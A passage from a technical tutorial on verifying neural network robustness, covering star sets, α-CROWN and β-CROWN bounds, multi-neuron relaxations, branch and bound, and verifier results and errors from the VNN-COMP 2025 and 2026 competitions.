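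4. **Solve LPs for the margins only.** The hidden bounds can come from whichever of the two earlier methods gave the tighter interval for each neuron.
5. **Solve LPs for the hidden neurons.** This helps most on deep networks without training for certifiability. The relaxation factor can start near 1 and fall as far as time allows.

Steps 4 and 5 are worthwhile only if δ is close to the radius that the faster methods can certify. In the experiments of Salman and colleagues, the average radius certified with star sets was at most 43% larger than with DeepZ. If DeepZ certifies 0.01 and the user needs 0.03, even a full star set will probably fail, and the time is better spent on methods that split unstable neurons into cases.

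The order changes when the input set is very small, such as when only a few pixels vary or the set is a short line between two images. Few neurons are then unstable, and the exact star method may finish almost as quickly as the approximate one. It also returns a counterexample when the label is not safe. VeriVITAL's *Star Set Reachability* suggests dividing a larger input set into smaller ones, since fewer neurons are unstable on each piece. This works when a handful of pixels vary, but halving the range of each of 784 pixels would produce 2^784 pieces.

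For sigmoid and tanh networks, RStar is the natural step after DeepPoly.

### What an "unknown" result justifies

An "unknown" result, a timeout or a memory error does not establish whether the label can change at that δ. None of these outcomes is evidence that the network is fragile, and any smaller radius already certified remains valid.

When some test images remain undecided, the share of robust images is known only as a range. If a method certifies 70 of 100 images, an attack finds adversarial examples for 12, and 18 remain undecided, the robust share is between 70% and 88%. Reporting only the 70% could make the network look less robust than it is, and would hide how much of the shortfall from 100% comes from the method.

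Some tools offer a probabilistic guarantee when every sound method fails. NNV can run the network on sampled inputs and use conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses the errors on those samples to predict a range for new errors. With the settings in its tutorial, the outputs for at least 99% of inputs drawn in the same way should stay within the predicted range, with 99% confidence. VeriVITAL reports a result in 210 seconds for a street-scene network with 65.9 million parameters, and reports that deterministic tools, including NNV's star method, ran out of memory on its large segmentation networks. This guarantee doesn't provide a certified radius, because it can leave 1% of perturbed images uncovered and an attacker can search for those images.

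## Getting bounds tighter than star sets

The over-approximate star certifies a radius of 2/5 on the toy classifier, whose true radius is 2/3. A verifier can tighten its bounds by tuning DeepPoly's lower lines for the margin, by adding constraints that link several neurons, or by splitting unstable neurons into cases. Tuned lines can at best match a star that solves LPs for every neuron, but they need no LPs. Joint constraints and splitting can give tighter bounds than the star, and on the toy classifier each certifies the full 2/3.

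### Tuning the lower lines to the margin

DeepPoly and CROWN choose each neuron's lower line from l and u alone, without accounting for how the neuron affects the margin. Since every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, a program can instead search for the slopes that give the largest lower bound on the margin. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2020) uses gradient ascent for this search, a method now called α-CROWN.

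1. Start from CROWN's slopes and compute the lower bound on the margin by back-substitution.
2. Compute how fast the bound changes with each slope, using the same automatic differentiation that trains networks.
3. Move every slope a small step in the direction that raises the bound. If a slope leaves the range from 0 to 1, reset it to the nearer end.
4. Repeat, and keep the best bound.

Every set of slopes along the way gives a valid bound, so the program can stop at any time.

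In the toy classifier, let a3 and a4 be the slopes for h3 and h4, so that h3 ≥ a3·x1 and h4 ≥ −a4·x1. Back-substitution then gives

m ≥ 1 − 2δ − (1 − ½a3 + a4)x1 ≥ 1 − (3 − ½a3 + a4)δ.

DeepPoly sets both slopes, a3 and a4, to 0, DeepZ sets them to ½, and CROWN sets them to 1. The bound rises with a3 and falls with a4, so the best choice is a3 = 1 and a4 = 0. This gives a bound of 1 − 2.5δ and raises the certified radius from DeepPoly's 1/3 to 2/5, which equals the star set's radius.

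The table follows the search at δ = 0.39, starting from DeepPoly's slopes. Each step moves a slope by twice its gradient.

| Step | a3 | a4 | Lower bound on m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.170 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0 | −0.094 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0 | −0.018 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.025 |

With the same l and u, the best slopes give exactly the triangle LP's bound, and so match the star, because the slopes correspond to multipliers in the LP's dual, as Salman and colleagues showed. Gradient ascent may not find the best slopes, however.

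Optimised slopes can also beat an LP that uses looser values of l and u. Suppose we add a second-layer neuron g = ReLU(h1 + h2 − ½h3 − h4 − 1) to the toy classifier, set δ = 0.35, and make the new margin 0.02 − g. The input to g is −m, which is always negative at this δ, so g is always 0 and the label is safe. DeepPoly bounds the input between −1.35 and 0.05, so it treats g as unstable. An LP that uses these bounds relaxes g with the chord between them, which lets g reach 0.044, so the LP fails to certify the label. Optimised slopes lower the upper bound on the input from 0.05 to −0.125, which proves that g is always 0 and the margin is 0.02.

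The LP cannot make this correction because it needs l and u as fixed numbers. Xu and colleagues point out that turning them into variables would make the problem nonlinear. A full star avoids this by solving separate LPs for the input of g, and it finds the same −0.125. The proof that the star's bounds are never looser than DeepPoly's holds for any slopes, so α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than an LP with inherited bounds, but not tighter than the full star. It is faster than the full star, however. Xu and colleagues estimate that optimising the slopes on a graphics processor is 10 to 100 times faster than solving an LP.

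They also plot one example over 200 steps. The bound starts far below the bound from an LP that uses CROWN's intermediate bounds, but quickly overtakes it. A new LP that uses the optimised intermediate bounds is only slightly tighter.

The VNN-COMP 2026 competition provided a larger test of slopes alone. Konstantin Kaulen entered SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal program that runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and then stops. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 544 properties in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982. The gap varied greatly between benchmarks. On a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and the winner 121. On residual networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two collections of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes, SuperSimple proved none, while the winner proved 127 and 139 respectively.

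Those two zeros make optimised slopes look weaker than they are, because both benchmarks leave out images that plain CROWN can certify, and SuperSimple ran on a machine without a GPU.

### Relaxing several neurons together

At the star's worst point in the toy classifier, all the remaining error comes from the chords on h1 and h2. Each chord is the best straight upper bound for its own neuron. Together, though, they allow h1 + h2 to reach x1 + 2δ, which is too high by at least δ everywhere in the box, because

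h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + δ.

There are four cases to check.

- If both neurons are on, the sum is 2x1, and x1 ≤ δ.
- If only h1 is on, the sum is x1 + x2, and x2 ≤ δ.
- If only h2 is on, the sum is x1 − x2, and −x2 ≤ δ.
- If both are off, the sum is 0, and x1 ≥ −δ.

With this constraint and the star's lower lines h3 ≥ x1 and h4 ≥ 0, the margin satisfies

m ≥ 1 − (x1 + δ) + ½x1 = 1 − δ − ½x1 ≥ 1 − 1.5δ.

The certified radius is 2/3, which is the exact value. The constraint cannot be any tighter, because h1 + h2 equals x1 + δ at all four corners of the box. Reaching this radius also requires the right lower lines. With DeepPoly's lower line of 0 for h3, the bound would be 1 − 2δ and the radius only 1/2.

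kPoly, a 2019 method from the group that developed DeepPoly, finds such constraints automatically.

1. Choose a small group of k unstable neurons.
2. Bound each neuron's input, and also the sums and differences of the inputs.
3. Divide the resulting region into the 2^k on/off cases. The outputs are linear in each case.
4. Compute the convex hull of all the cases, which is the smallest convex region that contains them, and add its sides to the LP as constraints.

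The sums and differences in step 2 are essential. In the toy classifier, the inputs to h1 and h2 each range from −2δ to 2δ, but their sum is 2x1, which never exceeds 2δ. With only the two separate ranges, a program would have to allow both inputs to equal 2δ at once. There h1 + h2 would be 4δ, but the joint constraint allows only 3δ, so the constraint would be invalid. The convex hull would consist of the two separate triangles and add nothing to the star.

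Because the number of cases doubles with each neuron, the groups have to stay small. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) approximates the convex hull instead of computing it exactly. On image classifiers from earlier papers, its verifier certified up to 14% more images than the best previous results for ReLU networks, up to 30% more for sigmoid networks and up to 34% more for tanh networks. The larger gains on S-shaped functions fit the finding of Choi and colleagues that extra lines help more there than on the ReLU.

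Tjandraatmadja and colleagues got past the single-neuron barrier without grouping neurons, by relaxing each output in terms of all the neuron's inputs. For h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), this gives two upper bounds,

h1 ≤ x1 + δ and h1 ≤ x2 + δ,

and the chord is their average. For h2 the bounds are h2 ≤ x1 + δ and h2 ≤ −x2 + δ. Adding h1 ≤ x2 + δ to h2 ≤ −x2 + δ gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2δ, and the certified radius is 1/2. A neuron with n inputs can have up to 2^n such bounds, so a program adds only the ones that its current solution violates.

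| Relaxation of h1 and h2 | Upper bound on h1 + h2 | Worst-case margin | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chord per neuron (star set) | x1 + 2δ | 1 − 2.5δ | 2/5 |
| Each neuron with its own inputs | 2δ | 1 − 2δ | 1/2 |
| Both neurons together | x1 + δ | 1 − 1.5δ | 2/3 |

Joint constraints do not give the exact radius on every network, as Mao and colleagues proved. Splitting has no such limit.

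### Splitting neurons into cases

Branch and bound computes a quick bound and splits a neuron into two cases, on and off, only if that bound fails. It then bounds each case, drops the cases it can certify, and splits the rest. The smallest bound over all the cases is valid for the whole input box. The exact star method instead splits every unstable neuron it meets.

At δ = 0.6, the toy label is safe, but the triangle LP gives a lower bound of −0.5. The table shows how branch and bound certifies the label. In each case, the program recomputes l and u before it draws the chords.

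| Case | Lower bound on m | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole box | −0.5 | split h3 |
| x1 ≤ 0 | 0.2 | certified |
| x1 ≥ 0 | −0.3 | split h1 |
| x1 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 0.1 | certified |
| x1 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | −0.3 | split h2 |
| x1 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 ≤ x2 | 0.1 | certified |
| x1 ≥ 0, x1 + x2 ≥ 0, x1 ≥ x2 | 0.1 | certified |

Three splits produce four final cases, while the exact solution has six regions. Splitting h3 also determines whether h4 is active, because both neurons depend on the sign of the same pixel.

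The order of the splits matters. If the program split h1 first, the case x1 + x2 ≥ 0 would have the same lower bound as the whole box, −0.5. The worst point in that case is x1 = x2 = δ, where the chord on h2 still allows an output of δ although the true output is 0. Verifiers therefore score the unstable neurons by how much a split should raise the bound and split the one with the highest score. Good scoring can greatly reduce the number of cases, but there can still be 2^k of them for k unstable neurons.

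nnenum works on the same principle. It starts with coarse sets and refines them only when they fail to settle the question.

Bounding the cases by back-substitution is much faster than solving LPs, but it can give a negative bound for a case in which the margin is always positive. Suppose a verifier does not detect that h3 and h4 are never on together and reaches the case in which all four neurons are on. The conditions of this case hold only at x1 = x2 = 0, where the margin is 1. Back-substitution replaces each ReLU with its input and gets m = 1 − 2.5x1, but it then minimises this over the whole box. At δ = 0.6 the result is −0.5, and no neuron is left to split. Xu and colleagues proved that splitting with this kind of bound is incomplete for this reason, and that it becomes complete if an LP checks whether the conditions of each final case can hold.

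*Beta-CROWN* (2021) builds the conditions into the back-substitution, so that most cases need no LP. In the example, the case requires −x1 ≥ 0. Multiplying this condition by any β ≥ 0 and subtracting it can only lower the bound, so

m ≥ 1 − 2.5x1 − β·(−x1) = 1 − (2.5 − β)x1.

With β = 2.5, the lower bound is 1, the same as the LP's. The program optimizes β and the slopes together by gradient ascent. If the conditions of a case contradict each other, some choice of multipliers raises the bound as far as necessary, and the program can drop the case.

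Since computing each bound now consists of matrix multiplications, a graphics processor can work on many cases at once. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes batches of thousands, and *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) gives a limit in the tens of thousands.

In early experiments, Xu and colleagues tested whether a perturbation of a given size could make each of three CIFAR-10 networks, called Base, Wide and Deep, predict one chosen wrong label. They compared an LP-based verifier with their own, which bounds cases using optimised slopes. Both used the same rule for choosing neurons and had an hour for each task. On the Deep network, the LP-based verifier took 2,855 seconds on average and ran out of time on 54% of tasks, while the new verifier took 82 seconds and ran out of time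 on 1.6%. The new verifier examined about four times as many cases but spent only about 0.06 seconds on each, compared with almost 8 seconds for the LP-based verifier.

*Beta-CROWN* repeated the comparison in 2021 on tasks from the first VNN-COMP, using the same three networks. The table gives the average time and the share of tasks that timed out.

| Method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
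| Optimised slopes (Xu and colleagues) | 695 s, 17% | 496 s, 9% | 106 s, 1% |
| β-CROWN, older splitting rule | 226 s, 6% | 118 s, 3% | 6.1 s, 0% |
| β-CROWN, newer splitting rule | 118 s, 3% | 78 s, 2% | 5.7 s, 0% |

On the Base network, β-CROWN with the older rule examined 510,000 cases in a third of the time the earlier method needed for 120,000. The newer rule reduced the number of cases to 208,000.

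A verifier can also add cutting planes, which are linear constraints that every real input satisfies but that remove some points of the relaxation. The joint constraint h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + δ is an example. Current versions of α,β-CROWN use cutting planes inside branch and bound, including some that they derive from cases they have already settled.

### Results from VNN-COMP 2026

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 competition with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. Vibecheck, a verifier that its developers wrote over two months, mostly with the AI system Claude Opus 4.8, came second with 2,279. The zonotope-based PyRAT scored 1,814. Among the tools built on star sets, NNV scored 1,150, n2v 985 and nnenum 489. n2v is a new Python successor to NNV.

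The table shows how many properties each tool proved on the image-classification benchmarks. A dash means the tool has no result. The third column shows how many counterexamples α,β-CROWN found, which roughly indicates how many tasks no sound tool could prove.

| Networks | Tasks | Counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NNV | n2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, three datasets | 180 | 127 | 25 | 25 | 24 | 0 | 19 |
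| Residual, CIFAR-100 | 200 | 33 | 127 | 125 | 88 | 93 | 0 |
| Residual, TinyImageNet | 200 | 38 | 139 | 139 | 75 | 80 | 0 |
| Convolutional, trained for certifiability | 60 | 11 | 27 | 22 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| VGG16 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 16 | 15 | – | – |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 200 | 0 | 123 | 111 | 70 | – | 20 |

NNV's results are odd for a star-set tool. It proved no properties on the fully connected networks, which have 1,750 hidden neurons, but proved 93 and 80 on residual networks with millions of weights. n2v, which also uses star sets, shows the reverse pattern. NNV can also use conformal prediction, which scales to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. This would explain its results, but Ladner and colleagues do not state which method produced which verdict, so the 93 and 80 are weak evidence about star sets.

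### Wrong answers

Verifiers also gave wrong answers in the competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, credited NNV with 190 proofs on the 200 CIFAR-100 tasks, and α,β-CROWN with 100 proofs and 29 counterexamples. NNV's proofs and α,β-CROWN's counterexamples total 219, so the two verifiers received credit for opposite answers on at least 19 tasks.

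This happened because the 2025 organisers reran every counterexample on their own machine, where rounding differs slightly. Some of the images no longer broke the property there, so they could not refute a proof. When the organisers recounted with a tolerance of one millionth, nineteen of NNV's proofs became errors, and its score on the benchmark fell from 100 to zero. α,β-CROWN kept its score of 1,290 points.

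The 2025 competition also included a benchmark of 50 tasks with hidden counterexamples, so any claimed proof on it is probably wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples. The zonotope-based tool CORA claimed 18 proofs, and NeuralSAT, which combines splitting with techniques from logic solvers, claimed 12. All 30 claims incurred penalties in the recount but not in the strict count.

The 2026 rules are stricter about counterexamples. The input must lie exactly within the allowed set, and a counterexample refutes a proof only if the output actually breaks the property. If the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking it, the counterexample earns full points but does not refute the proof. Two tools can therefore still both score for contradictory answers on a borderline image.

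In the 2026 main track, α,β-CROWN and CORA each gave one wrong answer, nnenum gave 58 and NeuralSAT gave 94. NNV, PyRAT and Vibecheck gave none. These counts include missing or invalid counterexamples, so not all of them are false proofs. For example, Agate's developer traced part of the tool's poor result to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

A tool with no recorded errors may still be unsound, because the organisers can only catch a false proof if another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT claimed to prove all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Scores on the transformer benchmark are scaled to ACT's 200 claims, and this benchmark accounts for 38.5 of the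 56 points that α,β-CROWN missed.

### Where the plain methods survive

Most of the 2026 tools still use zonotopes, star sets or CROWN's linear bounds, but as one step in a larger search.

| Tool | Place | Relaxation | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | CROWN lines | optimised slopes, splitting, cutting planes |
| Vibecheck | 2 | CROWN-style lines, zonotopes, star sets | optimised slopes, splitting |
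| PyRAT | 3 | zonotopes | splitting of inputs and neurons |
| NNV | 5 | star sets | exact star sets, conformal prediction |
| CORA | 6 | zonotopes | splitting of inputs and neurons |
| SuperSimple | 9 | CROWN lines | optimised slopes |
| nnenum | 11 | star sets, zonotopes, DeepPoly-style lines | exact splitting |

Only SuperSimple relies solely on an incomplete bound, and Kaulen built it as a baseline. NNV tries its relaxed star first, then a tighter star with a zonotope filter if that fails, and the exact method last.

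α,β-CROWN still leaves some images undecided. Kaulen trained six image classifiers for certifiability and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 tasks, or 5%. The undecided share was highest, at 14%, for a wide CIFAR-10 network at δ = 2/255. α,β-CROWN certified 60.3% of images for that network, so its true robust share is between 60.3% and 74.6%, compared with 85.4% accuracy on unaltered images.
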